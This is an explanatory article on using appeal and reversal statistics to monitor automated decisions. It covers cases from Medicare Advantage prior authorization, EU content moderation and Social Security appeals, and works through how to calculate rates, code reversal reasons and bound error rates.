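# Monitoring automated decisions through appeals: reversal rates by rule, shifts in outcomes, and bias between parties

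## Decisions, appeals and reversals: the quantities to track

Automated decision-making is the use of software to settle questions about people and organisations, such as whether an insurer pays for a hospital stay, whether a post stays online, or whether a household qualifies for a benefit. The software may be a machine-learning model or a set of fixed rules. Both count as automated decision-making in *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025), a briefing from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data. According to the briefing, a decision that a clerk signs off is in effect still automated if the clerk accepts the output mainly because a machine produced it.

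People can contest many of these decisions, and their appeals leave a record. The organisation that runs the system and answers for its decisions (the operator) can count how often the people and organisations affected (the parties) appeal, and how often a reviewer then reverses the decision. It can also break the counts down by rule, meaning the policy, criterion or legal provision that a decision cites as its ground. The counts take little extra work to collect because the appeals happen anyway, but they are easy to misread.

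### From decision to reversal

In US health insurance, a doctor or hospital often asks the insurer to approve a service in advance, a step called prior authorization. The insurer approves the request, refuses it, or approves part of it, say 10 of 14 therapy sessions. After a refusal, the patient or doctor can appeal by asking the insurer to reconsider, and the insurer either upholds its decision or overturns some or all of it. Medicare Advantage is the branch of the public Medicare programme that private insurers run. *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), an analysis by the US health policy organisation KFF, reports that these insurers refused 4.1 million requests in full or in part in 2024, 7.7% of the total. Only 11.5% of those refusals led to an appeal, but 80.7% of the appeals succeeded at least in part. Some insurers use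 AI to review requests, and the totals include decisions made with and without it.

Content moderation has a similar path on a larger scale. Under the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), a platform that removes a post or suspends an account must file a statement of reasons in a public database. In *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026) collected 630 million of these statements, which eight large platforms had submitted in the second half of 2025. A user who disagrees with a decision can complain through the platform's internal system and can also take the dispute to an independent out-of-court body. Users appealed 165 million decisions through the internal systems in two years, and platforms reversed about 30% of them, almost 50 million, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows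 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026).

Those totals combine decisions by human moderators with decisions by software, so they can't be used to calculate an error rate for AI. Separating the two would be hard even with the underlying data. Trujillo and colleagues cite earlier research showing that X, Facebook and Instagram reported heavy use of fully automated moderation in their periodic reports but described the corresponding actions as not fully automated in the EU database.

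Procedures for challenging public benefits decisions existed before those decisions were automated. *Designing for Contestation* (Lyons, Velloso and Miller, 2021) uses Australian administrative law as a model for how people might challenge algorithmic decisions. An agency that is about to refuse someone should ideally warn them and let them respond. After refusing, it sends a notice explaining how to seek review, and the person can request a statement of reasons with the findings of fact, the evidence and the reasoning. The agency usually does the first review itself, and an external tribunal may do a second. Both are merits reviews, in which the reviewer considers the facts, law and policy and decides whether the refusal was right. A court considers only whether the agency followed a lawful process. If it didn't, the court can order the agency to decide again but can't make the new decision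 itself. It would therefore be a mistake to add court reversals to tribunal reversals, because a court's reversal is not a finding that the refusal was wrong.

AI-assisted arbitration fits the pattern badly. In arbitration, two parties agree to let a private decision-maker settle their dispute. Under the American Arbitration Association's *AI Led Arbitration Rules* (2026), software makes a preliminary decision and drafts the award, and a human arbitrator approves, edits or rewrites the draft. The parties then have ten business days to request corrections of clerical, typographical or calculation errors, but the arbitrator can't reconsider the substance of the decision. The association's *Optional Appellate Arbitration Rules* allow an appeal only if both sides have agreed to one.

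Courts provide little more data on reversals. Mayer Brown's *Canadian Court Annuls Arbitral Award for Delegation to AI* (2026) reports that in April 2026 the Quebec Superior Court annulled an award because the arbitrator had relied on an AI tool that invented every legal citation. But the court also held that an arbitrator's error of law is not a ground for annulment, as the law firm Gowling WLG's *Quebec court weighs in on AI use in arbitration* notes. An AI-assisted arbitration service could therefore have almost no reversals, whatever the quality of its drafts. The closest equivalent to a reversal is probably the human arbitrator's rewriting of the draft. The American Arbitration Association could count those edits, but outsiders could not, because the parties never see the draft, according to the association's *AI Arbitrator* page.

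### Three rates

Three quantities describe what happens to a set of decisions:

- appeal rate = appeals ÷ decisions open to appeal
- reversal rate = reversed decisions ÷ appeals decided on their merits
- reversals per decision = reversed decisions ÷ all decisions of that kind, appealed or not

The phrase "on their merits" excludes appeals that end without anyone judging whether the decision was right, for instance because the party withdrew or missed a deadline. Such appeals can be numerous. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026), from one of the out-of-court bodies that hear DSA disputes, reports that in the vast majority of account-suspension cases the platforms are unable or unwilling to hand over the content that an independent review needs. Suppose 100 users appeal, and the reviewer gets no evidence in 40 cases and reverses the decision in 30 of the other 60. The reversal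 rate is 30 ÷ 60, or 50%. Dividing by all 100 appeals would give 30%, but that would count the 40 unexamined decisions as correct.

All the counts have to come from the same decisions, so the operator takes every decision made in one period (a decision cohort) and follows them until their appeals are finished. Many reversals issued in June belong to decisions made in March or April, so dividing June's reversals by June's decisions, though simpler, mixes cohorts. The operator also has to decide whether to count partial reversals, which KFF's 80.7% includes.

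When reviewers rule on every appeal, reversals per decision equals the appeal rate times the reversal rate. In Medicare Advantage in 2024, people appealed 11.5% of refusals, and insurers overturned 80.7% of those, or about 9.3% of all refusals. Neither 80.7% nor 9.3% is the share of refusals that were wrong, because the people who appeal are not a random sample of the people refused.

The two measures can even rank things in opposite orders. KFF also reports appeals in traditional Medicare, the government-run branch, for the 2022 fiscal year:

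| Service | Appeal rate | Reversal rate | Reversals per refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical equipment and supplies | 1.5% | 63.9% | about 1.0% |
| Hospital outpatient services | 6.6% | 22.2% | about 1.5% |
| Non-emergency ambulance transport | 19.6% | 26.3% | about 5.2% |

The last column is the product of the other two. Medical equipment has by far the highest reversal rate but the fewest reversals per refusal, because hardly anyone appeals.

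### An example with two rules

In this invented example, a health insurer's system refuses 10,000 requests in a quarter. It refuses 8,000 under Rule A because documents are missing, and 2,000 under Rule B because it finds no medical need for the treatment. Parties appeal 10% of the refusals under each rule, and reviewers decide every appeal on its merits.

| | Refusals | Appeals | Reversed | Reversal rate | Reversals per decision |
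|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule A (missing documents) | 8,000 | 800 | 160 | 20% | 2% |
| Rule B (medical need) | 2,000 | 200 | 120 | 60% | 6% |
| Both rules | 10,000 | 1,000 | 280 | 28% | 2.8% |

The overall reversal rate of 28% is the average of the two rules' rates, 20% and 60%, weighted by the number of appeals: 0.8 × 20% + 0.2 × 60% = 28%. A manager who saw only the overall rate would miss that Rule B produces a fifth of the refusals but 43% of the reversals.

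Reviewers may reverse more decisions under Rule B simply because medical need is more debatable than whether a form is in the file, so the difference in rates doesn't show that the system handles Rule B three times as badly. The 160 reversals under Rule A aren't necessarily all errors by the system either. KFF notes of the Medicare figures that an overturned refusal may mean that the insurer should have approved the request at the start, or that the request first arrived without the documents to justify it. In the second case, the system's decision was correct for the file it had.

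### Confidence scores, calibration and case mix

Many systems attach a confidence score to each decision, an estimate of how likely the decision is to be right. EDPS recommends that systems provide such scores so that the staff who oversee them can judge how far to rely on an output. The scores are useful only if they are well calibrated, meaning that they match how often the decisions are right. If the insurer's system gives 1,000 refusals a score of 0.9 and is well calibrated, about 900 of them are right. If qualified reviewers re-decide all 1,000 and find that only 800 are right, the system is overconfident.

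A well-calibrated system can still make many wrong decisions. If a system gave every case a score of 0.7 and was right 70% of the time, it would be perfectly calibrated but still get three cases in ten wrong. Staff couldn't use the scores to find those cases, because every case would have the same score. Appeals alone can't establish whether a system is calibrated, because they provide little information about the decisions that nobody contested.

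Case mix is the proportion of each kind of case among those decided. The insurer's refusals are 80% Rule A and 20% Rule B, but it could also sort them by type of treatment or by hospital. A case-mix shift, which machine-learning papers call covariate shift, is a change in these proportions while the system decides each kind of case as well as before. The operator can cause one by accident. EDPS suggests that a system for welfare claims should pass unclear cases to a human, such as those where income records conflict with the income the claimant declared. That seems sensible, but it leaves the system with easier cases on average, so the reversal rate of automated decisions may well fall even though the software is no better at any given case.

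### Four reasons a reversal rate can move

A reversal rate can change because of decision quality, case mix, who appeals, or the reviewers' standard.

Decision quality is the one operators usually have in mind. It changes when the system becomes more or less likely to get a given kind of case wrong. For example, an update to the insurer's document reader might stop it from recognising scanned signature pages. The system would then refuse complete applications as incomplete, and appeals under Rule A would succeed more often.

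A change in the mix of cases can move the reversal rate in the same way, even if nothing has gone wrong. Traditional Medicare's overall reversal rate in 2022 was 28.7%. It would have been higher if more of the appeals had concerned medical equipment and fewer had concerned ambulances, even if every refusal had been decided as before.

Appeal rates vary widely. Among the large Medicare Advantage insurers, they ranged in 2024 from 1.6% at Kaiser Foundation Health Plan to 19.9% at CVS Health. Lyons and colleagues cite a survey of 519 social media users in which 245 had chosen not to appeal, some because they didn't know how and some because they expected no answer. An easier procedure can lead more of these people to appeal. The European Commission's *Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content* announced that, on 30 November 2026, the Commission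 had made binding a set of commitments by Meta to make moderation decisions on Facebook and Instagram easier to challenge. Meta has four months to carry them out, and its reversal rate could easily change in 2027 for that reason alone.

A change in the number of appeals can move the reversal rate and reversals per decision in opposite directions, even when the refusals are the same. Suppose a simpler form had brought the invented insurer 100 extra appeals under Rule B, and 30 of them had succeeded. The reversal rate would be 50% (150 ÷ 300) instead of 60%, which looks like an improvement, while reversals per decision would be 7.5% (150 ÷ 2,000) instead of 6%, which looks like a deterioration.

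Reviewers may also become more lenient, begin to accept late documents, or work under new instructions. Lyons and colleagues ask whether a human or an algorithm should carry out an internal review, and whether an algorithmic review would just return the same decision. If it did, the reversal rate would drop to nearly zero once the operator introduced algorithmic review, and wrong refusals would stand.

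In the DSA figures, platforms reversed about 30% of the decisions that users appealed internally, while out-of-court bodies overturned 52% of the cases they closed in the first half of 2025. The out-of-court figure, from the European Commission, covers just over 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok. Outside reviewers may be stricter with the platforms, but users who take a dispute that far may also have stronger cases than the millions who appeal internally.

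## Recording decisions so that a reversal can be traced to a rule and a reason

To find out why a reversal rate changed, an operator has to know what each decision was based on. Staff can rarely reconstruct this afterwards, because by the time an appeal succeeds, the rule may have new wording, the vendor may have replaced the model, and the file may contain documents that arrived after the system refused the claim. The operator therefore has to save a record when the system makes each decision and add the appeal to it later.

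The Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that advises agencies on procedure, recommends in *Quality Assurance Systems in Agency Adjudication* (2021) that agencies store four things for each case: who decided it and who helped, its procedural history (including the result of any review), the issues and how the agency resolved them, and any other data the agency finds helpful. If an AI system was involved, the record of who decided and who helped should also include the model version and the prompt (the standing instructions the model receives).

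### The record

The right-hand column follows one invented refusal by a health insurer.

| Field | What to save | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Case identifier | One number that stays with the case through every appeal | 48213 |
| Decision and date | The result, and the day the system issued it | Refused, 12 March |
| Rules cited | Every rule the decision relies on | Rule B (medical need) |
| Rule version | The wording in force that day | Version 3 |
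| Model and prompt version | The exact release, prompt text and settings | Model 7.1, prompt 12 |
| Confidence score | The number as the system produced it, unrounded | 0.913 |
| Evidence seen | A fixed copy or list of what the system read | Referral letter, two scans |
| Human involvement | What a person actually did | Nurse approved the refusal without opening the scans |
| Appeal possible | Yes or no, with the deadline | Yes, until 11 May |
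| Appeal date | Blank until an appeal arrives | 2 April |
| Outcome | The ruling, its date, and whether the operator carried it out | Reversed in full, 20 June; treatment approved 24 June |
| Reason code | Why the reviewer reversed | New evidence (specialist's report of 28 March) |

The evidence field should hold a fixed copy of the evidence, because case files can gain documents after a decision. If the record only links to the file, a reviewer who opens it in June will see the specialist's report and may conclude that the system ignored it. The field for human involvement should record more than a yes or no, since "yes" would apply both to the nurse in the example and to a nurse who read everything and rewrote the refusal.

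The denominator of an appeal rate depends on which decisions could be appealed. The US Social Security Administration, which pays federal disability benefits, counts its hearing judges' unfavorable decisions, partially favorable decisions and dismissals as appealable. Its *Appeals to the AC as a Percentage of Appealable Hearing Level Dispositions* lists 128,689 appeals against 325,925 appealable rulings in the 2010 fiscal year, or 39.5%. Including fully favorable decisions, which claimants seldom have reason to appeal, would lower the rate without any change in claimants' behavior.

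The outcome field has to record partial reversals separately, because organisations count them in opposite ways. KFF counts a partly overturned refusal as overturned in its Medicare Advantage figures. The Ministry of Housing, Communities & Local Government counts a split appeal decision as not overturned in its criteria for judging English councils' planning decisions (*Improving planning performance*, 2024). An operator that stores "reversed in part" as its own outcome can calculate the reversal rate either way.

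A ruling may also not be carried out. Appeals Centre Europe rules on social media disputes, but its decisions do not bind the platforms. It sent platforms more than 1,000 decisions on disputes from three civil society organisations and knows of only a handful that the platforms carried out.

### When a decision cites several rules

If a decision cites two rules, how to credit a reversal depends on how the rules fit together.

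Sometimes a decision cites two rules, either of which would be enough to justify it. For example, a platform might remove a post as both hate speech and harassment. A reviewer who restores the post has rejected both grounds, so the operator counts a reversal for each rule. But if the reviewer finds that the post was harassment and not hate speech, the removal stands. The operator logs the decision as upheld, and the mistake about hate speech is missing from the statistics. To catch it, reviewers need to enter a finding for each rule: correctly applied, wrongly applied, or not examined.

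Other decisions need every rule they cite. Suppose a benefits agency counts a partner's earnings as household income under Rule P, and refuses households above an income limit under Rule L. If the partner moved out last year, the system misapplied Rule P and then applied Rule L correctly to the wrong number. Say reviewers reverse 100 such refusals and find the mistake in Rule P alone in 70, in Rule L alone in 20, and in both in 10. The agency could credit the reversals in three ways:

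| Method | Rule P | Rule L | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reversal to every rule cited | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| Equal shares | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| One reversal to each rule the reviewer faulted | 80 | 30 | 110 |

Counting reversals against the rules that reviewers faulted is the only method that identifies Rule P as the main problem, but it requires reviewers to name the faulty rule. Without those findings, it's probably best to count each reversal against every rule the decision cited. Each rule's total is then easy to interpret as the number of reversed decisions that cited it, whereas half a reversal doesn't correspond to anything that happened. Some decisions will appear in two rows, so the operator has to calculate the overall reversal rate from the decisions themselves, not by adding up the rows.

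### Matching reversals to their cohort

Reversals can come long after the original decisions. Appeals Centre Europe accepts disputes about posts that a platform removed in the previous six months, and then takes between two weeks and three months to rule. A removal on 1 January could lead to a reversal at the end of September, when the platform may well be running a different model. Counting that reversal against September's decisions would then attribute the mistake to the wrong model.

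Calendar counting also goes wrong when volume changes. Suppose a system makes 10,000 decisions a month, reviewers eventually reverse 4% of them, and every reversal takes three months to arrive. The operator sees 400 reversals a month. If the volume doubles in July, the figure drops to 400 ÷ 20,000, or 2%, and stays there until October, when reversals of July's decisions start to arrive. If the volume falls back to 10,000 in January, the figure jumps to 800 ÷ 10,000, or 8%, for three months, even though the rate for every cohort is still 4%.

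Something like this may have happened in published figures on Social Security appeals. A claimant who loses inside the agency can sue, and the court can send the case back for another decision (a remand). *A Government Success Story* (Ray and Lubbers, 2015) reports that court remands fell from 49.5% of new court cases in the 2010 fiscal year to 37.2% in 2013. But according to the agency's dataset, *Court Remands and New Court Cases Filed*, a case may spend months or years in court, so the cases remanded in a year aren't necessarily the ones filed in it. New filings grew by 53% over those three years, from 12,256 to 18,779, while remands grew by 15%, from 6,072 to 6,993.

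If every remand had come one year after filing, the 2013 figure would be 6,993 ÷ 16,422, or 42.6%. With a two-year lag it would be 6,993 ÷ 14,236, or 49.1%, almost where the series began. The published ratio went back up to 47.4% in 2014. Timing could explain much of the earlier fall, but knowing how much would require the filing date of each remanded case.

England's planning ministry calculates reversal rates by cohort. It takes all the decisions a council made over two years, waits nine months after the last of them, and calculates the percentage overturned on appeal. For its assessment in early 2025, it used decisions from April 2022 to March 2024 and appeal results up to December 2024. If more than 10% of a council's decisions were overturned, the ministry can let applicants apply to the national Planning Inspectorate instead of the council.

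The nine-month wait is long enough for most appeals to finish, but it gives earlier decisions more time to be overturned. A decision from April 2022 has had up to 33 months, and one from late March 2024 only nine. An operator with dates for every decision can use monthly cohorts and give each the same time, for example by comparing March's and June's decisions after nine months each. Comparing both after three months gives an earlier, rougher reading. The operator shouldn't compare a finished cohort with a recent one, which will look better because many of its appeals are still pending.

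### Reason codes

Reviewers reverse decisions for reasons that have very different implications for the system. Five codes cover most of them:

| Code | When it applies | Did the system decide wrongly? |
|---|---|---|
| Original error | The decision was wrong on the file and the rule as they stood that day | Yes |
| New evidence | The decision was right on that file, but later evidence changed the result | No |
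| Change of rule | The decision was right under the old wording, but the reviewer applied a new one | No |
| Reviewer discretion | The rule allowed either result, and the reviewer preferred the other | Not clearly |
| Procedural default | The party won because someone missed a step, and nobody judged the merits | Unknown |

More than one reason for reversal can apply to the same case. A refusal may have been wrong from the start, and the party may also have sent a new medical report with the appeal. Once a reviewer has judged the merits, they should first check for original error by asking whether the decision would stand without anything that arrived later. If "new evidence" took priority, an original error would go unrecorded whenever the party attached a new document.

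Evidence that the operator should have collected is harder to classify. If the rule required the system to request hospital records and the system refused the claim without requesting them, the records are new to the file, but the refusal was still an error in the original decision.

Discretion is also easy to confuse with new evidence. Smith (2003), the minister responsible for benefits, reported to the British Parliament that tribunals changed decisions for three main reasons: new evidence at the hearing, a different view of the same evidence, and the claimant's presence, which shed new light on the existing evidence. A different view of the same evidence is discretion, unless no reasonable reader of the file could have held the original view. The claimant's presence could be coded as either discretion or new evidence, so the operator has to pick one and record the choice.

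The reviewer should assign the code when ruling on the appeal, because the team that built the system has an interest in attributing reversals to new evidence. It's also worth having a second reviewer code a sample of, say, 50 reversals without seeing the first codes. If the two disagree on 15 of them, the codes are too vague to support a trend.

The codes can change the picture considerably. Suppose the invented insurer's reviewers had coded their reversals under Rule A (missing documents) and Rule B (medical need) like this:

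| | Original error | New evidence | Change of rule | Discretion | All reversals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule A | 32 | 128 | 0 | 0 | 160 |
| Rule B | 48 | 54 | 6 | 12 | 120 |

Original errors account for 4% of appeals under Rule A (32 ÷ 800) and 24% under Rule B (48 ÷ 200), compared with reversal rates of 20% and 60%. Most reversals under Rule A happened because people sent in a missing document. A clearer request for documents might prevent those reversals, but a better model wouldn't.

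### The Social Security Appeals Council's codes

The Appeals Council is the last level of appeal inside the Social Security Administration. According to the agency's *AC Grant Review Actions as a Percentage of All AC Dispositions*, the Council can deny or dismiss a request for review, send the case back to the hearing office, or issue a new decision. Human judges make the original decisions, but the Council faced the same problem as the operator of an AI system. It received many thousands of appeals a year and had no systematic record of what had gone wrong.

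*Artificial Intelligence for Adjudication* (Glaze, Ho and colleagues, 2022) reports that the Council's analysts used to describe the problems in a case mostly in free-form notes. Council members had a fair idea of the common mistakes, but they couldn't bring about significant policy changes without data. The most frequent reasons for remand hardly changed from year to year, which suggested that judges were learning little from the cases sent back to them.

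In March 2008 the Council introduced an electronic form, the Appeals Case Analysis Tool. The form follows a decision tree that staff had built from the agency's policies, with about 2,000 possible outcomes for a disability claim. It grew to more than 500 questions, but the analyst answers only those that apply to the case. A year later the Council added forms that record the courts' reasons for remands. By 2012 it had identified 170 types of error.

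Staff displayed the results as heat maps, tables shaded to show how often each reason occurs in each hearing office or court. Ray and Lubbers explain that if one judge made a particular error repeatedly, the Council could send that judge a training module on it, but if nearly all judges had trouble with the same policy, the policy itself was probably unclear. An operator can use its own records the same way. Errors that begin with one model version suggest a fault in that version, while errors under one rule across every version suggest that the rule is badly written.

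The Council sent back 21.8% of the appeals it closed in the 2010 fiscal year and 14.3% in 2014, and Ray and Lubbers credit the data programme with much of the improvement. But Ray helped to run the programme, and the decline didn't last. The rate fell to a low of 10.4% in 2017 and had risen to 18.1% by 2024, according to the agency's *AC Remands as a Percentage of all AC Dispositions*. Glaze and colleagues, who include Ray, acknowledge that remand rates also vary with the reviewers, so neither the fall nor the rise measures the judges' work alone.

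The agency also publishes the ten most common remand reasons for each fiscal year from 2010 to 2024, in *Top 10 Remand Reasons Cited by the AC on Remands of RRs*. The percentages are shares of all the reasons cited in that year's remands. They are not reversal rates, and treating them as rates can mislead badly. Inadequate evaluation of a claimant's mental limitations rose from 6.3% of cited reasons in 2010 to 9.4% in 2013, an increase of 49%. But remands became less frequent over the same period, falling from 21.8% to 17.1% of closed appeals. If the average remand cited as many reasons in 2013 as in 2010, this reason became only about 17% more common per appeal:

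(9.4 × 17.1) ÷ (6.3 × 21.8) ≈ 1.17

Shares also depend on one another. In 2024, one reason, about vocational evidence, jumped to 7.9% of citations, which lowered the share of all the others even if they were cited as often as before.

Changes in the labels make the series harder to follow. "New Evidence Presented Upon Administrative Appeal / Review" accounted for 7.0% of citations in 2016. A new label, "New Evidence Presented to Agency (Reasonable Probability)", appeared in 2017 with 5.6% and fell to 2.4% by 2018. Its wording matches a stricter test that Ray and Lubbers describe in the Boston region, where claimants had to show a reasonable probability that the evidence would change the outcome. Claimants may have submitted as much new evidence as before, but less of it met the test. An operator that revises its codes should therefore number the versions and recode a sample of old cases under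 the new list to see how much of a change comes from the labels.

Some of the labels explain very little. "Special case processing" was the most common reason in 2022, at 10.0%, and "Other" came second in 2019, at 4.9%. Most of the rest would count as original error in the five-code scheme, including "Record Inadequately Developed", which means evidence was missing from the start. None of the top-ten labels refers to reviewer discretion or a change of rule. Many concern poor reasoning, such as a judge rejecting a doctor's opinion without adequate explanation. After a remand for that reason, a new hearing may well end in another refusal, so the record should separate "sent back" from "reversed" and link to the final result.

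### Correct decisions that tribunals changed

The president of Northern Ireland's appeal tribunals reports on the quality of the benefit decisions that come before them, separating decisions that were incorrect when officials made them from correct decisions that the tribunal altered anyway. The Social Security figures blur this distinction. The latest edition, the Department for Communities' *President of Appeal Tribunal Report on Standards of Decision Making* (2025), covers 2021–22. Claimants registered 4,269 appeals that year, and the tribunals monitored 661 of them. The original decision was incorrect in 61 of those, or 9.2%, up from 5.8% the year before.

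The tribunals also altered 36.9% of correctly made decisions. That is about 221 cases if the percentage is of the 600 correct decisions, or about 244 if it is of all 661. If the tribunals also altered all 61 incorrect decisions, they changed between 43% and 46% of the monitored decisions, and only about a fifth of those changes corrected an official's error. An operator who saw only the reversal rate would have thought the decisions far worse than the president did.

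Even this report merges two of the five codes. It says tribunals altered correct decisions either because they accepted evidence the official had been unwilling to accept, which is closer to discretion, or because they received additional evidence. The edition for 2019–20 and 2020–21, the Department for Communities' *President of Appeal Tribunal Report on Standards of Decision Making* (2024), adds detail on the incorrect decisions. In 2019–20, 78% of them had a single recorded reason, so at least there, dividing a reversal among several causes was a fairly small problem. The most common reason was that the official had investigated inadequately and so decided on too few facts.

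The latest figures came out in February 2025, nearly three years after the period they describe. An operator that codes each reversal as it happens would have the same information much sooner.

### Reversals without a review

Procedural defaults can outnumber every other kind of reversal. When a user brings a dispute to Appeals Centre Europe, the centre asks the platform for the disputed content. If the platform doesn't supply it within 30 days, the centre may issue a default decision in the user's favor. Between April 2025 and March 2026, the centre overturned 1,714 platform decisions after reviewing the content, upheld 1,193, and issued 7,378 default decisions.

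| Calculation | Result |
|---|---|
| Overturned after review ÷ all reviewed: 1,714 ÷ 2,907 | 59% |
| Overturned after review or by default ÷ all decisions: 9,092 ÷ 10,285 | 88% |
| Overturned after review ÷ all decisions: 1,714 ÷ 10,285 | 17% |

The reversal rate is 59%, counting only appeals that someone judged on the merits. The 88% figure is too high because it counts every missing file as a wrong decision, and the 17% figure is too low because it counts them all as correct.

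Whether default decisions count as reversals also changes which type of decision has the highest reversal rate. After review, the centre overturned 63% of decisions to leave reported content up, 52% of decisions to remove content, and 35% of account suspensions, though the figure for suspensions is based on fewer than 150 cases. Counting the roughly 5,000 default decisions on suspensions as reversals would move the rate for suspensions from the lowest of the three to the highest, at about 98%.

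Defaults still need a separate count, because a high number is a sign of a problem with the operator's records or its cooperation. In some suspension disputes, the platforms told the centre that they couldn't locate the content, even though the user had supplied all the agreed identifying details. A platform that had stored the offending post under the case identifier when it suspended the account could have sent the post to the centre.

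## What reversals prove about wrong decisions when few people appeal

An operator that codes its reversals learns a lot about the decisions people appealed but very little about the rest, which made up 88.5% of refusals in Medicare Advantage in 2024. People choose whether to appeal, and that choice can depend on whether the refusal was wrong. Unappealed refusals may therefore be wrong more or less often than appealed ones, so the reversal rate may not be a good estimate of the error rate, meaning the share of all refusals that were wrong.

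### One reversal rate, three error rates

Three hypothetical insurers each refuse 10,000 requests and receive 500 appeals. At each insurer, accurate reviewers reverse 400 wrong refusals and uphold 100 correct ones.

| | Wrong refusals | Appeal rate, wrong refusals | Appeal rate, correct refusals | Reversal rate | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insurer 1 | 500 | 80% | 1.1% | 80% | 5% |
| Insurer 2 | 8,000 | 5% | 5% | 80% | 80% |
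| Insurer 3 | 9,500 | 4.2% | 20% | 80% | 95% |

Someone who saw only the appeals couldn't tell the three insurers apart. The reversal rate matches the error rate only at Insurer 2, where people appeal wrong and correct refusals equally often.

Insurer 1 is probably the most realistic, since people with a strong case have more reason to appeal. But Insurer 3 is also possible, because the sickest patients could have both the best claims and the least energy to pursue them. In Connole's *OIG MA Report Draws Health Plan Ire, but Expert Wants Transparency* (2026), the health policy researcher Miranda Yaver points out that older people in cognitive decline may find it especially hard to appeal.

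An audit of Medicare Advantage shows that the reversal rate can be far higher than the error rate. The inspector general of the US Department of Health and Human Services had coding experts and physicians examine a random sample of 247 refusals that 15 large insurers issued in the first week of June 2019. The resulting report, *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns* (2022), estimates that 13.3% of refused requests met Medicare's coverage rules (95% confidence interval 8.9% to 19.3%). According to KFF, more than 80% of appeals succeeded in 2019. Using that reversal rate as the error rate would have overestimated errors about sixfold.

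### The range that the 2024 figures allow

Reversals do set limits on the error rate. The appeal and reversal rates for Medicare Advantage in 2024 split the refusals into three groups:

- appealed and reversed: 11.5% × 80.7% = 9.3%
- appealed and upheld: 11.5% − 9.3% = 2.2%
- not appealed: 88.5%

Suppose for now that the reviewers were always right, so every reversed refusal was wrong and every upheld refusal was correct. Nobody has reviewed the unappealed refusals. The error rate was 9.3% if all of them were correct, and 97.8% (9.3% + 88.5%) if all of them were wrong. The gap between these limits equals the unappealed share, so only more appeals or a review of unappealed refusals can narrow it without further assumptions.

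The upper limit on the error rate falls to 80.7%, the reversal rate, if we assume that unappealed refusals were wrong no more often than appealed ones. This assumption is fairly mild.

The lower limit of 9.3% holds only if the reversals corrected original errors, and some of them surely didn't. The 2022 audit estimates that 2.8% of refusals both met the coverage rules and had been reversed within three months. In 2019 as a whole, people appealed 7.5% of refusals and won more than 80% of those appeals, so insurers reversed at least 6% of refusals. If the two figures described the same refusals, fewer than half of the reversals would have corrected an original error. This comparison is rough because the audit covered 15 insurers and left out later reversals, and the interval around its estimate runs from 1.4% to 5.7%. Still, if only half of the 2024 reversals corrected errors, the lower limit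 would be 4.6%.

The audit also gives an idea of how far a lower limit can fall below the true figure. Reversals within three months had corrected 2.8 of the 13.3 percentage points of wrong refusals, or about a fifth. Insurers had reversed every wrong refusal in the sample that someone appealed. Most of the others stood because nobody had challenged them.

### Refusals of nursing-facility care

A reversal rate near 100% does not prove that nearly every decision was wrong when few people appeal. The HHS Office of Inspector General's *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026) covers requests for admission to skilled nursing facilities, which provide short-term nursing and therapy after a hospital stay. In June 2024, 19 insurers refused 12% of these requests. People appealed 18% of the refusals, and the insurers overturned 95% of those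 appealed.

A companion report covers two more expensive kinds of care. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care* (2026) gives the appeal and reversal rates for all three, and the limits follow from them as before:

| Type of care | Appeal rate | Reversal rate | Lowest error rate | Highest error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-term care hospital | 36% | 36% | 13.0% | 77.0% |
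| Inpatient rehabilitation | 31% | 43% | 13.3% | 82.3% |
| Skilled nursing facility | 18% | 95% | 17.1% | 99.1% |

The reversal rate for nursing facilities is more than twice either of the others, but the lower limits are only about four points apart and the ranges overlap almost entirely. The figures therefore don't establish that insurers decided nursing-facility requests worst. The HHS Office of Inspector General concludes more cautiously that some patients were wrongly refused necessary care at first, and that the refusals nobody appealed are concerning.

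NaviHealth, a subsidiary of UnitedHealth Group, processed half of the requests for the 19 insurers and refused 14% of them. Insurers that processed requests themselves refused 11%, and other contractors refused 9%. These rates imply that naviHealth issued about 58% of all refusals. The insurers overturned 97% of the naviHealth refusals that people appealed. If people appealed naviHealth's refusals as often as everyone else's, the reversal rate for the rest was roughly 92%, so the high rate isn't peculiar to naviHealth.

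*New OIG Findings Underscore Barriers to SNF Care in Medicare Advantage*, by LeadingAge, an association of care providers, states that naviHealth uses an algorithm to decide requests. LeadingAge then asks why insurers are allowed to keep using contractors whose tools "get the decision wrong with this level of frequency". That question applies the 97% reversal rate for appealed refusals to all refusals. The inspector general's summary does not mention an algorithm, and its stated concern is whether insurers train and oversee their contractors properly. LeadingAge also reports that the inspector general's office plans to examine a sample of case files, which could show how many of the first decisions were wrong.

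### Why genuine reversals are a lower bound whoever appeals

In *Accounting for Trust and Safety*, Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison (2026), all at Meta, turn the lower limit into a formal test for content moderation. They consider a narrow group of automated removals, such as those under one policy, in one language and by one model version. The paper is theoretical and reports no data.

It uses three numbers. D is the number of removals in the group, R is the number that the platform reversed on appeal, and F is the unknown number that were wrong. "Wrong" here means inconsistent with the platform's own policy as it stood at the time, not wrong in the eyes of a court or the public. The argument needs four assumptions about the reversals:

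| Assumption | An example of how it fails |
|---|---|
| Every counted reversal belongs to a removal in the group | The log includes posts removed in an earlier period |
| Each removal counts once | Two successful appeals about one post count as two reversals |
| The reviewer uses the same evidence, policy version and standard | The user explains the context of a joke for the first time |
| A reversal means that the removal really was wrong under that policy | The reviewer restores a post by mistake |

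The proof is short. By the first two assumptions, the reversals are distinct removals from the group. By the other two, each of those removals was wrong. The reversed removals are therefore a subset of the wrong removals, and a subset can't be larger than the set it comes from:

R ≤ F

The proof holds no matter who appeals. If only angry users appeal, or only those who understand the form, R may fall far below F, but it can't exceed F. The appealed removals would need to resemble the rest to give an estimate of the error rate, but not to give a lower bound on it.

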